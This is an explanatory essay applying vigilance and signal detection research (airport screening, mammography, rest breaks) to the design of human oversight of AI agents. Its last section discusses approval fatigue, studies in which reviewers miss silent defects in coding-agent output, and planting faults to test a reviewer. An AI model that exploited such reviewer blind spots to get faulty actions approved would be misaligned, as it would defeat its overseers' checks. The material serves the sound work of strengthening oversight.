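The planted weapons at airports come from a system called threat image projection. When a screener stops a bag with one, she is notified that the threat was artificial. Many countries require the system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under European rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must have extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

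The system may also improve detection directly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The comparison is weak evidence, since airports that adopt such a system may also differ in training or equipment. The performance data are classified, so outsiders have trouble checking how well the system works.

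Planted signals fail if monitors can recognise them as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

The problem was much worse when the system placed a weapon among loose items in a tray. Raters found a flaw or an implausible scenario in 65 per cent of those images, compared with 8 per cent when the weapon was in a bag or suitcase. (More than half the images showed trays, so these figures imply an overall share of about 41 per cent, not 34. The researchers deliberately included extra missed threats and corrected some results for this, which may explain the gap.) An airport could avoid many unrealistic images by planting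 weapons mainly in bags, but screeners might then look less carefully at trays.

Planted signals can train a monitor to look for the wrong things. Becker and colleagues had 160 students search for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, detection of that letter improved most and detection of the other did not improve. An airport that plants only guns and knives should therefore not expect its screeners to find more bombs.

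Planted signals may not need to match real ones as closely when the objects are realistic. The planted guns and knives in Wolfe's bursts differed from the ones people had to find later, but detection still improved. The letters T and O have no features in common, whereas most guns have a similar shape. An organisation should still vary its planted signals and include the faults that matter most, even if they are rare or hard to simulate.

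Finally, planted signals take up time and attention. The 21 that the formula suggests for Ann would be a small burden. But researchers have mostly tested planted signals in tasks where at least 10 per cent of events were already signals. Reaching 10 per cent in Ann's job would require about 1,100 planted weapons for every ten real ones. If feedback on each took three seconds, as in the letter experiments, it would add 55 minutes to the work. A busy monitor could also miss a real signal while dealing with a planted one.

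Even without these faults, planted signals may be no better than double screening, an existing method in which two people examine each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted signals into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening. They may still have helped, since double screening may itself be effective, but a clinic that already has two readers may gain little by adding planted cancers.

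### Feedback

Truthful feedback can make a monitor more reluctant to report a signal. If Ann learns after every bag whether she was right, she almost always learns that a harmless bag was harmless, which reminds her how rare weapons are. Caruso and colleagues found that the rise in the criterion at low signal rates was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every answer than in studies with none. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and the studies also differed in other ways.

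Direct comparisons support the result. Song and Wolfe had people watch for road hazards and found the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Feedback given only at the end of a block of images had no clear effect in the meta-analysis, but that evidence all came from one publication.

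This seems to contradict Norman Mackworth's finding that feedback reduces the vigilance decrement. The likely explanation is that monitors learn from feedback how rare signals are, which raises their criterion, but feedback can also keep them interested, which may reduce lapses. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, since lapses cause more misses when signals disappear quickly.

A supervisor can try to keep the second effect without the first by giving feedback on planted signals and misses but not on correct rejections. The planted-signal experiment, which had 81 students, provides some support for this. Students who received feedback on the planted displays improved on both letters, while those who received none improved only on the letter planted more often, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

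Some researchers have used false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that some of their correct rejections were misses. The searchers adopted a more lenient criterion and found more of the rare targets. In a mammogram task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in the summary after each block, and participants became too willing to report cancer. A workplace could hardly do this for long, because monitors who found out would stop believing any feedback, including reports of real misses.

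### Payoffs and instructions

Changing the payoffs is the remedy that follows most directly from the formula. If the supervisor pays Ann more for each weapon she finds, or stops criticising her for delays, her best criterion falls. Williges's results suggest that the effect will be weak, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a later paper on searches for several kinds of target, is a little more encouraging. It reports that larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, although how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward for finding it.

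One reason may be that monitors rarely receive the reward for a detection. If one bag in a thousand contains a weapon, Ann could work for days without earning a bonus, while she would incur any penalty for a false alarm several times in every watch. An organisation that wants fewer misses should therefore first examine what happens to people who raise false alarms.

Instructions cost less than bonuses, but they have to address how people decide whether to report a signal. Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive. Security officers did change their criterion when Sterchi and colleagues instructed them to, but the experiment did not show whether the change would last through a long watch.

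Buser's experiment with screeners suggested that telling monitors the signal rate may also have less effect than letting them experience it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* likewise notes that expectations about target prevalence affect a search differently depending on whether they come from experience or from instructions. A supervisor who tells Ann to behave as if weapons were common is asking her to act against what she has learned from thousands of harmless bags.

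Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the object in each image that most resembled the target, rather than decide whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one, but they also picked something in every image without a target. Gillies and Kosovicheva then had participants pick the most similar object and decide whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second decision.

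Realistic training may make a monitor cautious from the start, so a steady hit rate does not prove that a remedy has worked. The supervisor should judge a remedy by how many signals people miss and how many false alarms they raise over the whole watch.

### The price of more detections

If Ann's d′ stays at 2.49, moving her hit rate from 65 back to 80 per cent raises her false-alarm rate from 1.8 to 5 per cent. In 10,000 bags with ten weapons, she would find 1.5 more weapons and raise about 320 more false alarms. At a checkpoint, each alarm leads to a second search, usually with an explosives test and a search by hand. If each second search took three minutes, finding the 1.5 extra weapons would take about 16 more hours of searching.

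The people who respond to Ann's reports would also notice the change, because about one report in 28 is correct with her late criterion and about one in 63 with her early one. If they start searching less carefully, some of the extra weapons she detects could still get through.

In real baggage screening, each extra weapon found may bring even more false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two curves are equally wide, but Sterchi and colleagues found a slope of about 0.6 for their security officers. With that slope, the same gain in hits would increase Ann's false-alarm rate to about 9 per cent. She would raise about 720 more false alarms to find the same 1.5 extra weapons, or 480 for each weapon. Before introducing a remedy, an organisation should measure how hits and false alarms change together for its own monitors, for example by running a short trial or collecting confidence ratings.

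It can also reduce the time lost to each false alarm. Suppose Ann sends doubtful images to a second screener, who clears most of them in ten seconds without opening the bag. A false alarm would then take much less time on average than a three-minute search, so Ann's best criterion would be lower. With her early criterion, about 1.6 per cent of the images she passed on would contain a weapon, compared with 0.1 per cent of the bags she sees. Weapons would still be rare enough for the second screener to become reluctant to report them, so the supervisor would need to check the second screener's misses too.

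## Restoring sensitivity and reducing lapses

Ben and Cara need different help than Ann does, because Ben has lost sensitivity and Cara's attention lapses. Their supervisor could slow the belt, improve the images, add an automatic cue or schedule more breaks. Which of these are likely to work depends partly on why attention fails during a watch, and researchers disagree about that.

### Resource depletion and the dispute over blood flow

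In their 2008 article *Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for resource theory, which holds that monitoring drains a limited mental capacity. People who do these tasks report high workload and stress. Hemmerich and colleagues add that several studies found a larger decrement when the task was more demanding, and that lack of sleep also increases the decrement.

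The physical evidence comes mainly from measurements of blood flow in the brain. Fraulini and colleagues report that blood flows faster when people begin a vigilance task, then slows as the task goes on. It slows more in successive tasks, where people compare each event with a remembered standard, than in simultaneous ones. Blood oxygen in the brain follows a similar course. Fraulini and colleagues interpret the slowing as a sign that monitoring uses up the brain's physical resources.

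However, blood flow in the brain generally follows brain activity. A monitor who had started to daydream might need less blood in the regions that deal with the task, so the flow could slow even though no resource had run out. Low blood sugar ought to make a shortage of fuel worse, but Hemmerich and colleagues mention studies in which it had no effect on sustained attention. This may be because the brain keeps a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and uses it when the task seems worthwhile. That would also fit evidence that rewards improve performance during a watch only briefly. Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether these reserves have any causal role.

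An older objection is that the theory is circular. If a drop in performance is the only evidence that resources have run low, then low resources cannot explain the drop. A fair test requires predicting which activities will restore performance.

### Mind-wandering and the loss of the task goal

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that mental capacity stays constant during a watch. In their resource-control account, the mind drifts to other thoughts by default, and keeping it on the task takes executive control (the ability to direct one's own attention). As this control weakens, more of that capacity goes to daydreaming.

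People report being off task more often as a watch goes on. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study in which executive control and the detection of signals declined together, though the correlation was small. Another study found no decline in control. The account's main weakness is that it leaves unclear why control should weaken. Opportunity-cost models suggest that it weakens because people, often without noticing, weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, and gradually put in less effort.

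Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras suggested a third cause. People can stop noticing an object if they attend to it for long enough, and Lleras wondered whether the same happens with thoughts (University of Illinois, *Give Me a Break*, 2011). If so, a monitor who keeps the goal of the task constantly in mind will gradually lose track of it. Briefly dropping the goal and then returning to it should keep it active.

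The accounts lead to different advice about the design of a watch:

| Account | Rest | Switching to another demanding task | Slower events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Should help most | Helps only if the new task draws on different capacities | Should help |
| Resource control | Helps if it restores control | May help if the new task is more interesting | May do harm by leaving more time for other thoughts |
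| Loss of the task goal | Helps, even if brief | Should help about as much as rest | No clear prediction |

More than one account may be right. Rann and Almor point out that several mechanisms can operate in the same task and produce the same decline.

### Slower event rates

The obvious remedy for someone like Ben is to slow the stream of events. Parasuraman's experiment with sounds suggests that this can prevent a loss of d′ in a successive task. It would probably not have helped Ann, because the criterion in that experiment almost certainly rose at the slow rate too. However, the more recent *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found no loss of sensitivity at 40 events a minute, and if fast events did not reduce sensitivity, slowing them cannot restore it.

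These experiments also compared tasks that were fast or slow from the start, so they did not test whether someone whose sensitivity has already dropped recovers when the stream slows.

Slowing the stream also makes the same work take longer, an effect the experiments leave out. An inspector who checks 60 bottles a minute gets through 1,800 in half an hour. At 30 a minute, the same bottles take her an hour, and she checks half of them late in the watch, when detections are usually lowest. Two inspectors could split the bottles and finish in half an hour, but that doubles the staff.

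If the problem is lapses, slowing the stream may make it worse. Rann and Almor explain that boredom accounts predict a decline when events are far apart, while overload accounts predict one when events come quickly. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, although another experiment did not reproduce this pattern. A supervisor should therefore measure the lapse rate with obvious planted signals before and after slowing the stream.

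### Stronger and longer-lasting signals

Making signals more conspicuous should raise d′ from the first minute, but it is less certain to slow the decline in d′. Hemmerich and colleagues cite larger decrements for signals that are hard to see, but signal strength did not significantly predict the loss of sensitivity in the 1995 meta-analysis. Fraulini and colleagues, who support resource theory, rely instead on a 1997 experiment by See, Warm and others, in which ROC plots showed the change in sensitivity that signal detection theory predicts for stronger signals.

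A remedy can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the decline. Suppose better X-ray images raised Ben's d′ by half throughout the watch, so that late in the watch it was 2.36 instead of 1.57. With the same criterion, he would then detect 78 per cent of weapons and wrongly stop 5.7 per cent of harmless bags, close to his original 80 and 5 per cent. He would still get worse during the watch, but from a much higher starting point.

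Longer-lasting signals mainly help people like Cara. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent concluded from the research available in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay visible. This is probably because, as with mammograms, a monitor can look again after a lapse. Detections alone do not show what happened to d′ or the criterion.

The benefit of keeping signals visible for longer depends on how long lapses last. In an invented example, a monitor is off the task 18.75 per cent of the time, and her lapses follow an exponential distribution with an average length of ten seconds. Because a lapse covered the whole signal, she would miss about 18 per cent of signals that last a fifth of a second, 7 per cent of those that last ten seconds and 1 per cent of those that last thirty seconds. An organisation could get much of this benefit by holding a suspicious reading on the screen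 until someone acknowledges it, provided that a response half a minute late is still useful.

### A visible standard

A monitor who can see a sample bottle beside the belt, or a printed limit beside a reading, does not have to remember what a normal event looks like. The best evidence that this helps maintain d′ is still Parasuraman's experiment with pairs of lights.

Research on memory load gives indirect support. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people did a spatial vigilance task while remembering either locations or verbal material. Performance declined significantly only when they had to remember locations. In Helton and Russell's own earlier studies, both kinds of memory load worsened the decrement, although remembering locations interfered more with a spatial task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which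 memory load made no difference.

The 1995 meta-analysis was less encouraging, but a visible standard is cheap and unlikely to do harm, so the bottle factory could try one before slowing the belt. The sample should be under the same light as the bottles and close enough for the inspector to compare them without looking away for long.

### Reliable cues

A cue indicates when or where a signal is likely. If cues are reliable, the monitor does not need to stay fully attentive between them. Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) tested automated cues in a simulated air traffic control task and found that they affected both detection and blood flow in the brain. Resource theorists would expect this if cues reduce the work of monitoring. But the result does not show that cues conserve a limited supply of attentional resources, since people who do less work would need less blood under any theory.

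A cue also adds information, which can help even a monitor who is fully alert. Suppose software marks 90 per cent of the bags that contain weapons and 5 per cent of those that do not. In 10,000 bags with ten weapons, it marks about 508 bags, nine of which contain a weapon. The odds against a weapon are 999 to 1 before marking, about 56 to 1 in a marked bag and about 9,500 to 1 in an unmarked one.

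Ann should therefore become much more willing to stop marked bags and much less willing to stop the rest, according to the formula for the best criterion. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she could find about 8.7 of the ten weapons with 88 false alarms, compared with 6.2 weapons and 150 false alarms using her best criterion without the cue. The calculation assumes that she adjusts perfectly and that the software's mistakes are unrelated to hers. If both tend to miss the same kind of weapon, she will gain less.

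The software does not mark one weapon in ten. With her new criterion, Ann would find only about 28 per cent of these unmarked weapons, compared with 62 per cent before. If she stopped looking at unmarked bags altogether, she would find none of them. An organisation that introduces cues should therefore count hits separately for marked and unmarked signals, because the overall hit rate can be high even when almost all the unmarked signals are missed.

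### Ariga and Lleras's experiment and its challengers

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, presented their experiment as a direct challenge to resource depletion. Eighty-four people in four groups did a repetitive computer task for about an hour, some while keeping a set of digits in memory. Performance fell steeply in those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not in the "switch" group, who stopped twice during the task to respond to digits.

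Recalling digits is, if anything, more work, so a theory of depletion would not predict that it restores performance. The University of Illinois reports that Lleras recommended brief breaks for long tasks such as studying for an exam.

However, the experiment was small, with about 21 people in each group. By the usual formula, a difference between two groups had to be at least 0.86 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A decline in one group and no clear decline in another can easily arise by chance in samples this small.

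Helton and Russell disputed the result in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012). Fraulini and colleagues list this study among those that did not compute signal detection measures, so it cannot show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed. In 2014, Ross, Russell and Helton found that a rest break did improve performance.

In an early experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, people watched for double steps on a clock like Mackworth's and also pressed a button when a light flashed. Detections fell and responses to the light slowed during the watch, but both changes were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. People also made fewer false reports at the times when they detected more signals and responded faster. A more lenient criterion would have increased false reports, so their sensitivity or attention must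 have been better at those times.

### Helton and Russell's comparison of rest with other tasks

In 2015 Helton and Russell tested whether the kind of interruption matters. A small oval flashed 50 times a minute, and participants pressed a key if it was 25 mm from the centre of the screen instead of the usual 20 mm. After two blocks, they were interrupted for about a minute and three-quarters, then did one more block. Those who rested during the interruption saw a countdown, because people who do not know when a break will end may have to stay alert for the restart.

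The first experiment had 266 participants. A′ rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in those who rested, but fell from 0.908 to 0.883 in those who carried on and from 0.910 to 0.886 in those who switched to watching for the letter O among similar shapes. Switching goals therefore preserved A′ no better than carrying on, which is hard to explain if the decrement comes from a fading goal. Ariga and Lleras could reply that pressing a key for a rare letter is too similar to pressing a key for a rare oval. The letter group's responses also slowed by only 33 milliseconds, compared with 70 in the group that carried on and 18 in the group that rested.

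The second experiment had 521 participants, longer blocks and two extra groups, who remembered either letters or the positions of dots during the interruption.

| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
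| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Only the rise after rest and the fall after carrying on were statistically significant for A′. (The published table seems to have swapped the test statistics for A′ and response time in the rest group. The confidence intervals show that the rise in A′ was the clearer result.)

Helton and Russell had predicted from resource theory that rest would be best and continuing the task worst. Remembering letters would come second, because it has least in common with the spatial task, and the other two activities could come in either order. The results fitted this prediction on both measures. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit it, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a match by chance at 0.017.

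This overstates the support for resource theory. Most theories would predict that people do best after a rest and worst after no interruption. If those two positions are fixed, the other conditions can fall in only six orders, two of which fit resource theory, so the probability of a match by chance is one in three. Both measures also came from the same people, so the second match adds less evidence than a new experiment would.

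The experiments were also very short, lasting about four and a half minutes and seven minutes. They are good evidence that rest restores performance on a fast, difficult task, but weaker evidence about the slow decline that Ariga and Lleras studied over an hour.

Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025), in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, compared two kinds of break, rest and a change of task. Forty-five students pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did the Stroop task, which is also demanding, and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. The benefit relative to that group was statistically significant for the change of task but fell just short of significance for rest.

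A model of accuracy and response times suggested that the two breaks worked differently. Participants who watched the film gathered evidence about the digit 3 as quickly afterwards as before, while the other two groups became slower. Those who had changed task seemed to compensate by waiting for more evidence before responding. But neither break reduced mind-wandering, which increased in all three groups. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had just 13 to 17 people. The task was also unlike most monitoring work, because participants pressed a key for nearly every digit.

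### What a benefit from rest can mean

Rest may restore a depleted capacity, but it also gives a monitor time to finish a daydream, makes the task seem new again and relaxes her eyes. It can also change her criterion. English mammogram readers recalled more women after each break, although their d′ had stayed about level during the session. Every account in this section therefore predicts some benefit from rest, so we cannot use the benefit alone to decide which account is right.

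Helton and Russell's use of A′ adds to the difficulty, because A′ changes with the criterion and with lapses. Suppose that a monitor's d′ stays at 2.2, so she gets no better at telling signals from non-signals. If c falls from 0.5 to 0 after a rest, A′ still rises from 0.909 to 0.922, nearly as much as in their first experiment. The larger rise in the second experiment could come from lapses. If c stayed at 0.3 and the monitor ignored a quarter of the events before the rest but none after it, A′ would rise from 0.866 to 0.917.

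Varying the length of the break would better distinguish depletion from a faded goal. If the cause is depletion, a longer rest should restore more, whereas a faded goal should return after any real interruption. Klein and Feltmate mention a study in which people interrupted after 40 minutes responded faster afterwards, with larger improvements after longer interruptions. This fits depletion better, though a longer break also gives more relief from boredom.

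A supervisor only needs to know whether rest reduces lapses or improves sensitivity in his own monitors. He can test this by planting the same mixture of obvious and difficult signals before and after breaks and recording misses and false alarms. If Cara misses fewer obvious knives after a break, rest has reduced her lapses. If Ben already caught all the obvious knives but catches more of the difficult ones after a break, with no more false alarms, rest has improved his sensitivity.

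### Scheduling rest and rotation

A monitor on a break detects nothing, so someone else has to take over. A schedule of 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off therefore requires one and a half people for every position. Without cover, the organisation would miss a third of all signals, far more than it would lose to most vigilance decrements. Breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes take up about a tenth of the time. They are easier to arrange when someone can pause the stream, as with a baggage belt, than when nobody can, as with aircraft on radar.

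The break schedule should also suit the work. In Buser's experiment with baggage screeners, ten-minute breaks made no clear difference to sensitivity during an hour of self-paced screening, because sensitivity did not fall without them either. Breaks probably help more when the machine sets the pace.

Rotation takes up less working time than rest because the monitor keeps working. Helton and Russell's results suggest that moving a screener from one X-ray machine to another will help her little, because the task is similar. She would probably recover better if she spent the time talking to passengers or checking their documents. But nobody in these experiments rotated between real jobs, and neither person may be watching for a short time during each handover.

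### Responses that require looking

An organisation can also try to prevent lapses by making the monitor respond to events, but pressing a key is not enough. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment pressed a key for about six digits in every seven and still reported more mind-wandering as the task went on. Their accuracy was 94 per cent just before they reported being on task and 89 per cent just before they reported being off it, so they could keep responding fairly accurately while thinking about something else.

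Lapses may persist even when a task requires people to look at each stimulus. Participants in the ANTI-Vea had to look at each arrow to report its direction, yet the psychometric curves still showed lapses in noticing displaced arrows. People can apparently attend to an arrow's direction and neglect its position.

The response should therefore depend on the same feature that makes an event a signal. The heart-rate technician could type in a patient's current reading, which she cannot do without seeing whether it is 38 or 83. Wrong or missing entries would also give her supervisor a direct measure of her lapses. She could not type 30 readings a minute, so the system would have to prompt her for one at unpredictable times, perhaps once every few minutes. This design follows from the evidence on lapses, but it needs its own trial. The extra work could worsen monitoring by someone who is already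 overloaded.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The table includes planted signals and feedback for comparison. "Evidence" refers to the effect on the decline during a watch, which is often less certain than the effect on overall performance.

| Remedy | Expected effect on d′ | Expected effect on criterion | Expected effect on lapses | Evidence | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
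| Slower event rate | Less decline in successive tasks | Little | May increase them | Moderate: experiments measured d′, but recent results conflict | A bored monitor daydreams more, and each watch covers fewer events |
| Stronger signals | Higher throughout, perhaps with less decline | Uncertain | Fewer if signals attract attention | Mixed | Wasted expense |
| Longer-lasting signals | Higher if the monitor needs more time to judge | Uncertain | Same number, but fewer missed signals | Moderate, from detections only | Later responses |
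| Visible standard | Less decline in successive tasks | Little | Little | Moderate: one good test of d′, but the meta-analysis is less favourable | Slight: a few seconds for each comparison |
| Reliable cues | Higher, because the cue adds information | Lower for marked events, higher for unmarked ones | Fewer on marked events | Limited | The monitor misses signals that the cue misses |
| Rest | May recover | Often returns towards its early level | Probably fewer | Good for recovery of performance, weak for the cause | Cost of cover, and more false alarms if the criterion falls |
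| Rotation | Depends on how different the other task is | Uncertain | May reduce them | Weak: mostly A′ from experiments of a few minutes | Little recovery, and missed signals at handovers |
| Brief interruptions | Uncertain | Uncertain | May reduce them | Conflicting | Signals missed during the interruption |
| Responses that require looking | Little | Little | Fewer if the response depends on the signal's key feature | Weak: no direct trial | More work for an overloaded monitor |
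| Planted signals | Little | Lower | May reduce them | Moderate for overall hits | More false alarms |
| Feedback | Uncertain | Higher if it covers every event | May reduce them | Mixed | A cautious monitor becomes more cautious |

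## Designing the oversight of AI systems

Many organisations now rely on people to catch the mistakes of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program or handling a refund, with little direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74 per cent of 86 systems in use across 26 fields relied mainly on human evaluation.

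People who oversee AI systems do one of three jobs. Approvers allow or block each action before the agent takes it, reviewers examine finished work, and dashboard operators watch several systems at once and step in when something looks wrong. In all three jobs, a signal is a faulty action or output, and a false alarm occurs when the person rejects an acceptable one.

### What carries over from older watches

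Dashboard operators supervise automation, so their job is the most like Mackworth's clock. But many dashboards produce too many alarms rather than too few. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 figure from Vectra AI that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 83 per cent of them false. An operator who learns to ignore such alerts has raised her criterion because of the alarms rather than the time on watch, so a break will not lower it.

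Approvers have to respond to every action, but nearly all are sound, so approving can become a habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval given without close attention then looks the same as a deliberate one.

Reviewers of finished work usually set their own pace, as mammogram readers do, so their detections may decline less than those in laboratory experiments.

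Some features of overseeing AI systems have no close parallel in the older research. An airport screener mostly has to recognise a shape, whereas a code reviewer has to work out what could go wrong, and the evidence may not be on the screen until she runs a test. Faulty output from a language model tends to be as fluent as sound output, so sensitivity (d′) may be low from the first minute.

A model update can also change the signal rate overnight. Suppose a new model reduces faulty actions from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 should then raise c by about 0.93, according to the formula for the best criterion, if the stakes stay the same. A reviewer who rejects fewer actions after the update may therefore be adjusting correctly. But if the remaining faults are subtler, her d′ will also fall because the faults are harder to detect, not because she has changed.

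### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for designing oversight. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or response bias. They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An output can be fair by one definition and unfair by another, so the organisation has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits or false alarms.

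Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place monitoring within a wider framework in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and gather evidence until they have enough to intervene. To do this, overseers must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. The framework also covers whether they have the authority and the means to act, since even an overseer who detects every problem cannot prevent harm without a way to stop the system.

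These distinctions help locate a failure, but they do not correspond neatly to d′ and c. If a log omits the file that an agent deleted, the reviewer's d′ for that fault is zero however alert she is. If the log includes the file and she misses it, the cause could be a lapse or a cluttered screen. Gaube and colleagues list perceived costs among the influences on interpretation, but in signal detection theory costs affect the criterion.

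Experiments have begun to apply the theory to AI output. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. One varied what people knew beforehand, and the other varied how the screen presented the information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses language models rather than people as overseers. It separates sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (c) to find out whether a detailed account of an AI system's working steps makes errors harder to catch or only makes overseers more suspicious. Its subtitle reports a shift in the criterion.

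A brief search of preprints found no study that tracks people's d′ and c over a long watch of AI output, though one may exist elsewhere. For now, the claim that people overseeing AI become more reluctant to report faults during a watch, or less able to recognise them, is an extrapolation from other tasks.

### An experiment with silent and visible defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how people miss an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. Solutions with silent defects passed the automatic checks that participants had to run, while those with visible defects failed them and came with a comment explaining the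 problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that gave second reviews only to work people were unsure about would have missed most of the failures.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often they only reran the example supplied or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have.

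In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and repaired it in 26. The other two successes came by less direct routes. Most failures therefore happened before participants had any useful evidence to judge. A participant cannot tell sound code from faulty code if she runs only a test that both pass, whatever her response criterion.

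Participants resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. Performance therefore showed no vigilance decrement, and learning and feedback evidently outweighed any effect of time on task. The resolution rate also varied between tasks, from 8 to 75 per cent, which the researchers had not noticed in their pilot.

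### What a visible failure changed

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty.

A change in people's expectations would explain this well. The visible failure reminds them that the agent makes mistakes, so they need less evidence to suspect the next solution. A correct solution then restores their confidence. Some participants described something similar in interviews, including one who became suspicious of later output after noticing an obvious error.

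But the result does not show that the criterion moved. A lower criterion should also make people reject or needlessly change more correct code, and the main results do not include a false-alarm rate. Participants may instead have resolved more defects because they tested the next solution more carefully, which would raise d′, or because they stopped daydreaming, which would reduce lapses.

The comparison is also fragile. Only six people contributed the 11 cases with a correct task in between, and for them the silent defect always came last in the round. If the effect of the visible failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to 39 per cent, as for silent defects that came before the visible one, but it fell to 9 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

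The published counts are also inconsistent by one. The overall success rate after a visible failure is 40 per cent, or 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. A second significance test in the article fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, so the missing success probably belongs to the first group. Adding it makes little difference to the comparison.

### A design for a reviewer of agent actions

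Suppose Dana approves or rejects the actions of an agent that maintains a customer database. She works two-hour watches and reviews three actions a minute, about one in 500 of which is faulty. Her supervisor suspects that she misses more faults late in the watch. The last half-hour contains 90 actions, of which 0.18 are faulty on average. Collecting 135 natural faults from that half-hour would take about 750 watches, so he needs to plant faults to test his suspicion.

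For every action, the system should record when it appeared, when the reviewer decided, what they decided and which files or test results they opened. It should also record the time since the reviewer's last break and the model version. When reviewers reject an action, they can add how sure they are.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter reviews, fewer rejections and fewer requests for evidence as signs of fading attention. These changes are worth investigating, but they are weak evidence that attention has faded. Mammogram readers in England sped up during a session without a clear drop in hits, and Dana may reject fewer actions because a new model makes fewer mistakes.

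In each half-hour, the supervisor could plant two subtle faults, one obvious fault and three lures, which are sound actions that look suspicious. A subtle fault might update the record of another customer with a similar name, an obvious one might delete the whole customer list, and a lure might delete a record at the customer's own request. Over 72 watches, or about 14 working weeks, the first and last half-hours would each contain 144 subtle faults, 72 obvious ones and 216 lures. By the earlier calculations, this would be enough to detect a fall in hits from 80 to 65 per cent, a rise in lapses from 5 to 20 per cent, or a fall in rejected lures from 25 to 14 per cent.

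The agent's real mistakes are the best source of planted faults. Across watches or reviewers, each fault should appear equally often early and late in the watch, because its difficulty is hard to guess in advance. An agent's actions depend on one another, so a strange action inserted into a live task would stand out. The supervisor can avoid this by replaying a copy of an old task with one step altered. The software must block every planted action, even if Dana approves it. Because the planted actions never run, the supervisor can wait until the end of the watch to give feedback.

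The planted faults would raise the signal rate from 0.2 to about 3.5 per cent, so Dana may be less reluctant to reject actions than on an ordinary watch. To check, he could plant only one subtle fault per watch for a few months and see whether she misses a larger share of them.

The table shows which remedy each result points to, applying the earlier results for Ann, Ben and Cara to Dana. This assumes that lures are 1.5 standard deviations from subtle faults, that obvious faults are far from everything else, and that all these distances shrink in proportion to sensitivity.

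| State of the reviewer | Subtle faults rejected | Obvious faults rejected | Lures rejected | Ordinary actions rejected | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 80% | 100% | 26% | 5% | |
| Last half-hour, higher criterion | 65% | 100% | 13% | 1.8% | An easier way to query a doubtful action |
| Last half-hour, lower sensitivity | 65% | 100% | 29% | 11.7% | The customer's request shown beside the action |
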